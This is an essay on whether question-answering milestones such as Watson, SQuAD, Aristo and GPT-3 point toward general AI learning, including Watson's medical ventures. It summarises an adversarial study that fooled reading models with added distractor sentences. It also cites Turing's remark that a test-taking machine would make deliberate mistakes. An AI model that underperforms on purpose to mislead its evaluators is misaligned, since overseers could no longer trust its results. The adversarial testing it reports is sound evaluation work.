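# Do question-answering milestones in AI foreshadow general learning?

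## What the question means and which milestones raise it

In two games broadcast from 14 to 16 February 2011, IBM's computer system Watson played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money than anyone else on the show. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600, according to TV Insider's *On ‘Jeopardy!’ 15 Years Ago, IBM’s Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings*. Watson played without an internet connection. It mistakenly answered "Toronto" to a clue about a US city's airports.

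People drew opposite lessons within days. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thought that until then only humans had been able to handle language, with its nested structures of ideas, and called Watson "a stunning example" of computers starting to do so. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought this was too strong. Goertzel (2011), in *Watson*, argued that the program was much closer to a supercharged search engine than to a prototype robot overlord. In his view, Watson matched the text of a clue against large masses of possible answer text, and human-level intelligence needs a great deal that such matching barely touches, such as learning procedures, imagining sights and sounds, and coming up with new ideas. He still expected Watson's technologies to play some part in human-level AI when it came.

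Fifteen years after Watson's win, people still disagree about its significance. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* says the win "kicked off an era of natural language processing", though IBM has an interest in that view. TV Insider concludes that Watson was not a game-changer for AI. Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, thinks most Americans saw Watson as an oddity and quickly forgot it.

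Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Question answering is the task of returning an exact answer, rather than a list of documents, to a question in ordinary language. In the 1960s, Green and Raphael at the Stanford Research Institute required a question-answering system to store facts, find the relevant ones, and deduce a reasonable answer when no stored fact supplied it. A narrow system is built and tuned for one task and cannot take on others unless its makers rebuild it. A chess program is narrow, for example, however well it plays. General learning is the ability of one system to learn and perform many different tasks, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. A person who takes up chess one year and bookkeeping the next shows general learning.

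A milestone is a result that researchers or the public treat as marking progress in AI. A result can become a milestone even if it measures little. The Watson match became one even though Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) had warned beforehand, in *Building Watson*, that a handful of games would give no statistically meaningful measure of how well the system answered questions, because betting and luck affect the winnings so much. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host has to explain.

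### Three senses of "foreshadow"

The claim that a result foreshadows general learning can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about Watson often mean different ones.

- Reuse: later general systems take over the methods, data or tests of the earlier one. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when, as Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, note, IBM drew on many advances from a series of government-run question-answering contests to build Watson.
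- Transfer: ability gained on one task improves performance on another. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, relied on this when they trained parts of Aristo, their science-exam program, on general reading questions before giving it any science.
- Prediction: success on the task is evidence that general ability is present or near. Kurzweil read Watson's win roughly this way.

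Reuse, transfer and prediction need different evidence. Researchers can settle whether there was reuse by tracing what later builders took from earlier ones. To check for transfer, they train a system on one task and test it on another. To check for prediction, they compare scores on the question-answering test with performance on other tasks.

A result can pass on one count and fail on another, and SQuAD is an example. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Each question is about a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a stretch of text from that paragraph. SQuAD did well on reuse, since Clark and colleagues list it among the benchmarks researchers used to demonstrate the more general text-processing programs that came next.

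SQuAD did badly on prediction. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7 on it, against 91.2 for people. The score, called F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the right one, out of 100. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, then added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. They swapped the question's key words and names for others, invented an answer to the altered question, and combined the two into a statement, which crowdworkers edited. One paragraph named John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

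Across sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75 to 36. This slightly overstates the typical drop, because for each question Jia and Liang kept whichever of several added sentences hurt the system most. With one sentence picked at random, the systems still averaged only about 47, while people lost 3.4 points. A near-human score on SQuAD predicted poorly even how well a system would read the same paragraph with one more sentence in it. The experiment did not test transfer to other tasks, and there was little else to test, because these systems could only select part of a paragraph.

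Aristo is better evidence for transfer than for prediction. It scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's Grade 8 science exam, but these make up only about a quarter of the exam. Most of the rest need a diagram, and some need a written answer. Even the evidence for transfer partly reflects Aristo's design, because Clark and colleagues combined a version that had practised on the reading questions with one that had not, and the final score does not separate their contributions.

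### The milestones in order

- 1961: Green, Wolf and colleagues, in *Baseball*, described a program of that name that answered English questions about one season of American League games.
- Early 1970s: LUNAR answered geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. Its designer gave the fullest account of it later, in Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*.
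- 1999: The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, held its first question-answering contest, which NIST's *Overview* describes as the first large-scale evaluation of systems not tied to one subject. The set had 200 questions, two of which the judges dropped because the documents held no answer, as NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data* records, and the best systems found a correct response to more than two thirds.
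- 2011: Watson won at *Jeopardy!*. Its builders had measured their early progress against PIQUANT, IBM's own entrant in the TREC contests.
- 2016: Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Their own first model scored 51.0, against 86.8 for people.
- 2019: Aristo passed 90% on its part of the Grade 8 exam, where the best system of 2016 had managed 59.3%.
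- 2020 onward: General language models began to answer quiz questions without any training for the purpose.

Doubts about generality go back to early question-answering programs such as BASEBALL. It read questions from punched cards, looked up each word in a dictionary, identified the phrases, and produced what Green and colleagues called a specification list. For "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" the list gave the team, month and day, and marked the place as unknown. The program then searched its records for a matching game and printed the missing item. Harder questions took several passes. To count the days in July on which eight teams played, the program listed the teams that played each day, kept the days with eight, and counted them.

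A question could have only one clause and could not contain "and", "or" or "not", words like "most" or "highest", or anything about winning streaks. Green and colleagues expected to lift these restrictions, but they considered the problem of ambiguity largely unsolved. By their count, the question of whether the Red Sox won most of their games in July had five meaningful readings.

BASEBALL's developers called it a first step toward letting executives, military commanders and scientists question computers in plain English. They had tried to keep the program general, and thought most of it would work unchanged on another subject, such as voting records, once someone had written a few new routines. But they had not tested this, and admitted that until they did they could not say they had produced "a general question-answering program".

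In the 1960s, Woods worked out a way to turn an English question into a small procedure that a computer could run, using airline timetables as the test case. To show that the method did not depend on timetables, he applied it to very different data, the grammar that his own program used to parse sentences. LUNAR, which came later, let a geologist ask for the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the files listed the metal as AL203 and the rocks as TYPEAS.

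At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. It failed on 12% because of trivial slips, such as dictionary errors, and on 10% because of real trouble with grammar or meaning. The conditions were fairly easy, since questions had to concern what the database held and could not use comparatives. Otherwise, people could phrase their questions as they liked, and they received no coaching. The system never had a full trial in everyday use.

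By the early 1970s, one method could serve several subjects, but Woods himself moved it from one to the next. This reuse of a method by its designer was far short of general learning, because LUNAR did not get better at answering questions about rocks through practice on timetables, and it could not take up a new subject unless someone prepared it.

### Language models, and where things stand in 2026

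A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and can then use for many tasks. In pretraining, the first stage, they train it on a large, general body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often thousands or more for a single task. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training adjusts it toward those that earn a reward, for instance for being correct.

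*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, broke with the older pattern by skipping fine-tuning. The researchers gave the pretrained model an instruction in plain English, with or without worked examples, and didn't change its adjustable numbers. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. The last score matched or beat that of every model fine-tuned for the task that, like GPT-3, had no documents to consult. The same model could translate, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic. But it struggled on some tests of reading comprehension, so even GPT-3 combined a strong quiz score with weakness on a related task.

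In 2011, Goertzel was sure that within ten years Watson's descendants would play *Jeopardy!* without the stupid mistakes. Models that nobody built for the show now come close. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a free model that fits in a 9-gigabyte file, on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons. It answered 67.0% correctly. Watson got 75.4% in the 2011 match, counting even the clues on which it wasn't confident enough to buzz. Qwen did best on science clues (88%) and worst on the final clue of each game (48%), which tends to require lateral thinking.

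Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger general model, answered 96% of 300 random clues. Old broadcasts are all over the internet, so memorization could explain part of such scores. Noever and McKee therefore also tested the small model on clues that aired after its training ended. Its score dropped only two points, to 65%. Opus 4.8 got 95% on 300 of these recent clues, but it is newer and may have been trained on some of them.

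Noever and McKee go too far when they give Watson a score of zero, "by construction", on clues written after IBM built it, because the clues in the 2011 match were also new to Watson.

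## How Watson worked and what happened when it was given other tasks

Watson could answer clues it had never seen because it searched a library of text for possible answers, gathered evidence about each one, and ranked them with a formula it had learned from old clues. IBM called this design DeepQA. Ferrucci and colleagues said it was not specific to *Jeopardy!*, and IBM later tried Watson on other quiz questions, on medical exams, and in hospitals. Those attempts are the best evidence of how narrow Watson was.

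### One clue, step by step

The library held encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and other texts. A program enlarged it before the match by finding related web pages, cutting them into short passages and keeping the most informative ones. Watson also had databases of facts, but it could look up answers directly in them for fewer than 2% of clues, because the clues covered so many kinds of fact and phrased them in so many ways.

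To answer a clue such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" (Richard Nixon), Watson first analyzed the sentence. Several programs parsed it and looked for the focus, here "He", which is the part that the answer would replace to turn the clue into a plain statement. They also looked for a word giving the type of thing wanted, like "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer is castling. The Nixon clue has only a pronoun. About 12% of clues name no type, so Watson had to infer it from context. The other clues name too many types for anyone to write rules for each. A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 types, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample.

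Watson had to break some clues into parts. One clue called for the northernmost of the four countries with which the US had no diplomatic relations. DeepQA could first run the question of which countries these were through the whole system, get Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and then pick the northernmost from that list.

After the analysis, several search engines ran different queries on the library, and other programs pulled possible answers out of the results, such as document titles and names in passages. This produced several hundred candidates. At this stage the team cared mostly about not missing the right answer, since Watson could not answer a clue correctly if the answer was not among the candidates. For about 85% of clues, it was in the top 250.

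Checking hundreds of candidate answers closely would have taken too long, so Watson used quick tests to cut them to about 100. One test estimated how likely a candidate was to be the right type of thing.

Watson then searched again for each remaining candidate, requiring the candidate's name to appear with words from the clue. For Nixon, it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs, called scorers, rated how well such evidence supported each candidate. One counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest stretch of similar text. These two could not distinguish Ford from Nixon, because both names are in the same sentence with the same date. A third scorer compared logical forms, which are diagrams of who did what to whom. Nixon is the object of the pardon in the passage, and the clue's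 answer must also be the object of a pardon, so Nixon scored well and Ford scored lower.

Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A check on dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about which country shares the longest land border with Chile, simple search scores favored Bolivia, because newspapers had often reported on a border dispute. Geographical and other evidence moved the right answer, Argentina, ahead.

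Finally, Watson merged candidates that were different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and a trained ranker turned all the scores into a single confidence for each answer. Gondek, Lally and colleagues report in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that the training set came from about 25,000 old clues, which yielded 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer. Each pair had a label, right or wrong, and 550 numbers describing the evidence. The ranker learned from these pairs how much each kind of evidence should count. It used separate models for different classes of question, because a score that helps with a factual clue may be useless for a pun. Watson buzzed if its confidence in the top answer was high enough, given the state of the game.

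An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. Because Watson could examine many candidate answers at the same time, the team could spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores, and by 2010 they had cut the time to three to five seconds. Eliot Siegel, a Baltimore radiologist who later helped train Watson for medicine, says it ran on 90 servers with 2,880 cores.

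### Three years of tuning

A wrong answer costs a *Jeopardy!* player money, so Watson needed good estimates of when to stay silent. IBM therefore tracked percent answered, the share of clues that the system chose to answer, and precision, the share of those answers that were right. If a system answers only when its confidence is high, its precision should rise and its percent answered will fall.

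How much a system gains by answering selectively depends on its confidence estimates. Suppose two systems would each get 40 out of 100 clues right if they answered them all, but each answers only the 50 it is most confident about. If the first system's estimates are perfect, its 50 include all 40 clues it can get right, and its precision is 80%. If the second system's estimates are worthless, its 50 are effectively a random selection of the clues, and its precision stays at 40%.

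IBM analyzed almost 2,000 old games and found that winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Jennings averaged 62% and 92%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Watson's test scores, because human players could only answer when they beat the others to the buzzer.

IBM's earlier question-answering system, PIQUANT, did poorly on *Jeopardy!* clues. It had been among the top few systems in the TREC contests, where it got about a third of the questions right. After four weeks of adaptation, it got 13% right when it answered all of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues, and fewer than half right on the 5% it was most confident about. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, got less than 15% right. The team spent little time tuning either system, so these figures probably understate what the older methods could do. But the team also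 spent many months adding published techniques to the old design, with little effect, and eventually overhauled nearly everything.

The Watson team adopted DeepQA in late 2007. By the end of 2008, the system could answer 70 of every 100 clues and get about 49 right, a precision of about 70%. By the time of the 2010 article, precision had reached about 85% at the same answer rate, or roughly 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A core team of about 20 people had worked for three years and run more than 5,500 experiments, averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time each. Progress was slowing because the remaining problems were either very difficult or so specialized that solving them would help with few clues.

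IBM and the producers left some kinds of clues out of Watson's match. In one such category, the host explains that each clue joins two postal abbreviations and asks for the states, so "Vain" stands for Virginia and Indiana. Contestants have to learn a small new task on the spot, which Watson never had to do in the match. This is closer to general learning than recalling a fact is.

Watson still had to handle familiar puzzle categories such as Rhyme Time, in which the place where Pelé stores his ball is a "soccer locker". Puzzles make up only 2% to 3% of clues, but they usually fill a whole category of five, and getting all five wrong can lose a game, so Watson's designers gave them special processing.

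### What Watson learned and what people built

Watson did learn from data. Training determined the ranker's weights and the cutoff for the first round of filtering. Some of its playing strategy, such as how much to bet, came from reinforcement learning and statistical models of past games. But people chose the sources, decided which classes of question needed separate treatment, and wrote the scorers.

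*Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a set of slides by IBM's then chief medical scientist for care delivery, shows how this division of labor worked when Watson got something wrong. One slide is a flowchart for IBM's engineers, who first found out which step had failed. If the library lacked the answer, they added a source. If the search had missed an answer in the library, they improved the search or wrote a new one. If Watson had found the right answer but ranked it too low, they checked whether there was enough training data and, if there was, improved a scorer or wrote another.

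So training could make Watson better at using the evidence it already had, but only an engineer could add a new way of examining evidence, by noticing the need and writing the program.

IBM's engineers tried to avoid tricks that would work only on the show. Hand-made lists could not have covered so many types of answer, so Ferrucci and colleagues preferred general-purpose language tools that could work with ordinary text and existing databases. This gave them reason to hope that much of the system would be useful for other tasks.

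### The TREC experiment

IBM and Carnegie Mellon tested this hope in mid-2008 by giving DeepQA questions from the TREC contests. These were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues, and contestants had a week to answer 500 of them. At the time, DeepQA got more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues right, but without adaptation it got about 35% of the TREC questions right.

The researchers then added parts that suited TREC from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, the systems designed for it. Some of these parts worked out what type of answer a question called for, and others found things of that type in the text. Choosing and fitting them took just a few weeks. The researchers also trained a new ranker on TREC questions, since some scorers are more useful there than on *Jeopardy!* and others less. With both changes, accuracy rose above 60%, compared with below 50% for PIQUANT and OpenEphyra.

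In 2010 the team repeated the experiment. DeepQA now scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after it, nearly equal to its accuracy on new *Jeopardy!* clues. This time, the adaptation included a step that carried over what a model had learned from *Jeopardy!* questions.

The scores before adaptation are the most informative about transfer. They rose by about 16 points between 2008 and 2010, when the team was mainly trying to win at *Jeopardy!*, so work on one kind of question helped with another. But much of that work consisted of engineers writing better components, so the gain came largely from their engineering. It is weaker evidence that Watson itself had learned something from *Jeopardy!* clues that helped it with TREC.

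The step that carried over learning from *Jeopardy!* is closer to transfer in the strict sense. But Ferrucci and colleagues report only the combined effect of that step, the borrowed parts and the retraining, so nobody can tell how much the step itself contributed.

They also acknowledge that this was only one adaptation experiment, and the two tasks were similar. Both mostly required finding short facts that some document stated outright. Still, adapting DeepQA took a few weeks, far less work than rebuilding it, and it then beat systems that specialists had spent years on. It was less narrow than a chess program, although people had to prepare it for each new kind of question.

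### Medical questions

Medicine was a harder test for Watson. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that IBM announced the move just after the match and that a first product seemed possible in as little as 18 months. In slides posted by NIST, Siegel lists three things Watson needed for the change: new content, such as the *Merck Manual* and other medical textbooks, guidelines and journals; sample questions with correct answers, to learn new weights; and new programs for analyzing medical questions and evidence.

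Kohn thought some of the *Jeopardy!* programs could be reused. Those that reasoned about dates might help work out the order in which symptoms appear, and those for geography might be reworked for the human body, to follow a pain from the fingertips up the arm. Matching patients' everyday words to doctors' terms would require new programs.

The sample questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a contest for trainee doctors at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. One asks which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel condition. The answer is APC. These questions are medicine's closest equivalent to *Jeopardy!* clues, because each has a short answer that is probably in a textbook.

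IBM's researchers described an early test in *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!*. Watson got about 50% of 188 new questions right, according to a New Scientist report quoted in *Watson Turns Medic* (Gianchandani, 2012). That is far better than PIQUANT's first attempt at *Jeopardy!* but well below Watson's performance on the show, even though the format of the new questions suited Watson.

Unlike questions in that format, a real patient's case comes with many details, some of them irrelevant, and no single document contains the answer. IBM built a second system, WatsonPaths, for questions about such cases. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (*WatsonPaths*, 2017) first asked medical experts how they solved these questions. Many drew a diagram leading from symptoms through likely causes to a conclusion, and the researchers designed a program to do something similar.

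In one example, a 63-year-old patient has a tremor at rest, an expressionless face and difficulty walking, and the question is which part of the nervous system is probably affected.

- WatsonPaths picks out the symptoms and other relevant facts from the text.
- It asks Watson which disease causes these symptoms. Watson returns several answers, including Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease, each with a confidence.
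- It also works backward from the multiple-choice options. For the substantia nigra, a region of the brain, it asks Watson in which disease that region is most likely to be affected. Parkinson's is among the answers.
- It joins the two chains where they meet, at Parkinson's, and calculates how strongly the whole diagram supports each option.

The calculation treats each link as an independent reason to believe what it points to. Suppose the tremor points to Parkinson's with strength 0.8, and difficulty walking points to it with strength 0.4. The chance that both reasons fail is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the belief in Parkinson's is 0.88. If Parkinson's in turn points to the substantia nigra with strength 0.9, the belief in that answer is 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

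Lally and colleagues admit that this rule can go wrong. Fever is a finding of Lyme disease, and Watson may assign that link high confidence, but fever has so many other causes that it is weak evidence that a patient has the disease. They tried a version that reasoned from causes to effects, but it had not yet produced a detectable improvement.

The test used 500 new questions from medical exam preparation books, excluding any that needed an image. Guessing would get 19.8% right. A simple program that counted how often each option appeared in relevant passages got 30.6%. The medical version of Watson got 42.0%, and WatsonPaths got 48.0%. On the 156 questions that asked directly for a diagnosis, Watson got 53.8% and WatsonPaths got 64.1%.

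Even with all its medical adaptation, Watson was only about 11 points better than the counting program, which did little more than search and count. WatsonPaths added another 6 points but needed a lot of human preparation. Its designers made a small map of how diseases, symptoms, tests and treatments are related, and used it to decide which questions to put to Watson. They also wrote rules for reading laboratory values and for noticing words like "not". Medical students marked up patient descriptions for it to learn from.

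There was also one small sign of transfer between medical tasks. WatsonPaths had to estimate how reliable Watson's answers to its smaller questions were, and the researchers had made only a limited set of training examples for this. Training on 1,039 medical trivia questions from Doctor's Dilemma worked better, even though they differ in several ways from the questions WatsonPaths asks.

Lally and colleagues designed WatsonPaths to work in other fields too. They thought someone could replace the medical map with one for, say, car repair. BASEBALL's developers had a similar hope in 1961. For both systems, the evidence covers only the original subject.

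### Watson for Oncology

IBM's best-known medical product had a different relationship to the quiz-show system. Under the original plan, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York would provide 1.5 million patient case histories, according to MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012). Watson would look for earlier patients with similar symptoms and see which treatments had worked best, according to the report that Gianchandani quotes. If this had worked, Watson would have learned from what happened to patients.

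Watson for Oncology, the product that IBM sold, instead got its treatment recommendations entirely from training by a couple dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The health news site STAT investigated the product in 2017, and Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* republished the findings. The system searched the medical literature only for studies to show beside a recommendation, and it did not learn from whether patients had lived or died.

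*The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* describes Watson for Oncology slightly more generously. According to the paper, the system extracted data from the free text of medical records, chose treatments from consensus guidelines, and used machine learning to refine the choice. But in this account too, specialists from Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the system.

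STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer in which three oncologists, working with five IBM engineers, had to sort treatments into green for recommended, orange for alternatives and red for not recommended. There was little evidence on how to treat patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, but the doctors still chose colors. One of the oncologists, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that they did not have a randomized trial to support every decision. Later sessions would add real cases from the hospital to reinforce the doctors' preferences by repetition.

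The work was slow, and after nearly six years the system covered seven types of cancer. It was also difficult to update. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed worldwide within a week of a conference presentation, much faster than anyone could retrain the system.

Hospitals tested Watson for Oncology mostly by comparing its advice with their own doctors' decisions. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries, but only about 33% in a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it. High agreement shows that the system could reproduce existing practice, while low agreement may only reflect differences in how Danish and New York doctors treat cancer. Agreement rates don't measure whether patients did better, and as of 2017 IBM had not completed a study of patient outcomes.

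Watson also made plain mistakes. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, sometimes asked it about patients whose breast cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. It recommended a drug that Kang normally used only when the cancer had spread there, and supported the advice with a study of patients whose cancer had done so.

In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, then deputy health chief of IBM's health division, gave internal presentations that described the product's suggestions as "often inaccurate", according to a STAT report summarized in Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised*. According to the documents, the problem was how IBM's engineers and the Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had trained the system, including a failure to use real patient data. This conflicts with what STAT's reporters had heard about a plan to add real cases. Either way, doctors' opinions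 had replaced the millions of records in the original plan.

Another project, at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, achieved even less. The hospital used Watson to power the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would serve as a reference manual and virtual expert for doctors, as described in Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson*. M.D. Anderson spent more than three years and about $60 million on the project, much of the money going to outside consultants, and canceled the partnership in February 2017.

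### Technical causes and commercial ones

Some of the trouble came from the technology and the task. DeepQA needs many questions with reliable answers to learn how much to trust each kind of evidence. *Jeopardy!* had supplied IBM with tens of thousands of old clues that had agreed answers, but cancer treatment offered few such questions. Good doctors disagree, especially once a first treatment has failed, so the trainers' preferences had to serve as the right answers.

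Medical records were a second obstacle. Siegel's slides describe notes full of inconsistent abbreviations, misspellings and copied passages, and lists of patients' problems that contradict themselves. The electronic records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs went back more than 15 years, but nobody could search them for a word as simple as "rash". Lynda Chin, who led the M.D. Anderson project, said that teaching a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Watson's *Jeopardy!* library consisted largely of edited reference works and news, so playing the game had not prepared Watson for such records.

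The third obstacle was that even a system that read perfectly might not have had enough patient records to learn from. Chin pointed out that a hospital may have 10,000 lung cancer patients, which is not many for anyone trying to find the small groups who respond to a particular treatment. IBM had no network of hospitals to supply more data. This obstacle would have held back any system of the time that tried to learn from patients, whatever its design.

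Other causes were commercial or managerial, and they are not much evidence about what question-answering technology could do. IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row by the time of STAT's investigation, and the company was selling Watson for Oncology around the world before any independent study had shown that it worked. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient. Connecting the system to their records cost extra, and hospitals that did not connect it needed staff to type the information in. At M.D. Anderson, there were internal allegations of overspending and mismanagement, and an audit found violations of the hospital's purchasing rules under Chin's leadership.

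A language researcher writing in Language Log's *Ouch* thought the commercial causes mattered most. The researcher had met various IBM employees over the years and concluded that most of IBM's scientists understood the technology's limits, while its managers were in a hurry to make money from the *Jeopardy!* win. One Watson sales representative for autism tried to sell the system for analyzing diagnostic interviews but could not plausibly explain how it would help. This is one person's experience, but it fits STAT's finding that even some hospitals using Watson for Oncology misunderstood it. Staff at a Florida hospital, for example, told patients they were getting a "worldwide consultation".

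IBM rejected much of the criticism. It said that Watson for Oncology was improving quickly and would cover 12 cancers, accounting for 80% of the world's cases, by the end of 2017. It added that hospitals could adjust the system to local practice, and that the M.D. Anderson project was separate from the product it sold. Despite the criticism in those presentations, Norden saw no need for a clinical trial before selling the product, and compared one to testing parachutes at random on paratroopers. The comparison is weak because the benefit of a parachute is obvious and the benefit of Watson was not. An oncologist in Florida said of one case that the system had not told him anything he didn't already know.

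IBM's case was stronger where specialists were scarce. At a hospital in Mongolia with no oncologists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The person who reported this was not neutral, since he ran the Watson program at a Thai hospital whose parent company owned most of the Mongolian one. But general doctors would plausibly benefit from a leading cancer center's advice. Most of that benefit would come from the New York specialists whose advice Watson delivered.

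Watson for Oncology is therefore poor evidence about whether DeepQA could be adapted to new tasks. By then "Watson" was a brand for many products, and this one relied much more on doctors' choices than on finding and weighing answers in text. WatsonPaths and the Doctor's Dilemma test are better evidence, because they used the question-answering system itself and checked its answers against a key. They suggest that people could adapt Watson to medical questions with considerable effort, and that it then did moderately well.

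The health business did not last. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall* reports that IBM had spent about $4 billion on four health-data companies, and argues that IBM did not know what to do with them. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the business's data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Much of what it sold came from those acquisitions and had little to do with the system that played *Jeopardy!*.

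Watson did no better in education. IBM researchers spent about five years trying to build a tutor with it, and the textbook publisher Pearson joined as a partner in 2016, but they never got it to teach well. Satya Nitta, who led the research, later said that the team had missed the importance of engagement. A tutor has to keep a student interested and work out what the student has misunderstood, and finding the right answer to a question is only a small part of that job.

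## The view that question-answering milestones are steps toward general AI

People who saw Watson as progress toward general AI can accept that it struggled in medicine and education, because a narrow system can still be a step toward a general one. They have three main arguments. Language touches nearly everything people know, so progress in answering open questions should bring progress in many other areas. Researchers pursuing hard public goals invent methods they would not have looked for otherwise. And at least one narrow system, the Go program AlphaGo, led to much more general ones.

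### Language as a general ability

Kurzweil was impressed that Watson could handle the nested ideas in language. People nest ideas this way on any subject, so the ability to follow them ought to extend well beyond one topic.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a more careful reason for testing machines with questions. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. Questions and answers suited the game because they could cover almost any field of human activity. The sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. The sample answer to the sum comes after 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, which fits Turing's remark later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make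 deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

Turing also compared the game to an oral exam, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical one. It would be hard to prepare for this by memorizing answers, because each question depends on the previous answer.

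Watson never faced questions like these. It got one clue at a time, in a familiar style, and nobody asked it to explain or defend an answer. A machine probably has to be able to answer open questions before it can pass Turing's test, so IBM's research was heading in the right direction. But that is little evidence of how much further the research had to go, since a machine could answer open questions and still be far from passing the test.

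David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, seems to have seen the gap in much the same way. After the match, he named the computer on *Star Trek* as the aim, because people can ask it follow-up questions and it can ask its own (Markoff, 2011, *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*).

Google gives a simpler reason for treating open question answering as a benchmark for AI on the page for its Natural Questions data set, which is that people generally associate understanding a text and answering questions about it with intelligence. The association is reasonable when judging people, since someone who knows a lot about many subjects must have learned it. But the same inference doesn't work for Watson, because its knowledge came from a library that engineers chose and loaded.

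Some clues needed more than looking up a fact. Ferrucci describes one about a man who, on hearing that searchers had found George Mallory's body, told reporters he still thought he was first. The answer is Edmund Hillary, but the clue never mentions Mount Everest, which connects the two men. Another clue asked what had ended in 1918, according to a newspaper headline. An early version of Watson answered "a sentence" instead of World War I. The team fixed this partly by giving more weight to dates.

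The "Toronto" mistake shows how Watson could do well without such understanding. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city with one airport named for a World War II hero and another for a World War II battle. The answer was Chicago. Ferrucci told Markoff that many categories in the data had titles like this but answers that were countries, European cities or people, so Watson gave the title little weight. This was statistically sensible, and Watson had very low confidence in its answer. But a person who understands the words can usually tell whether a title is a joke or a plain instruction.

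The argument also conflates the range of subjects a system covers with the depth of its reasoning, a distinction IBM's own researchers made. In *Towards the Open Advancement of Question Answering Systems*, Ferrucci, Nyberg and colleagues (2009) rated *Jeopardy!* as broader than the TREC contests but requiring about as much inference. They expected that systems would have to trade off range against depth in the near term, because complex inference still required experts to write out a subject's rules by hand. A system could therefore answer questions on subjects from opera to geology with very little reasoning.

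The argument that question-answering milestones predict general AI is strong for a machine that can handle any line of questioning, because it is hard to see how a narrow system could do that. Every milestone up to Watson was a good score on one kind of question, for which the argument is much weaker.

### Hard goals as a spur to new methods

Ferrucci thought a goal could be valuable even if nobody reached it. IBM executives had spent several years looking for someone at the company to take on the *Jeopardy!* project, which most people thought was impossible. At the end of 2006, Ferrucci's group concluded that it should take three to five years. To recruit scientists, Ferrucci told them that they could spend five years publishing papers without addressing any of the big questions, or they could work on Watson and either solve the problem or learn why existing methods could not. He wrote that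 "even failure would advance the field significantly."

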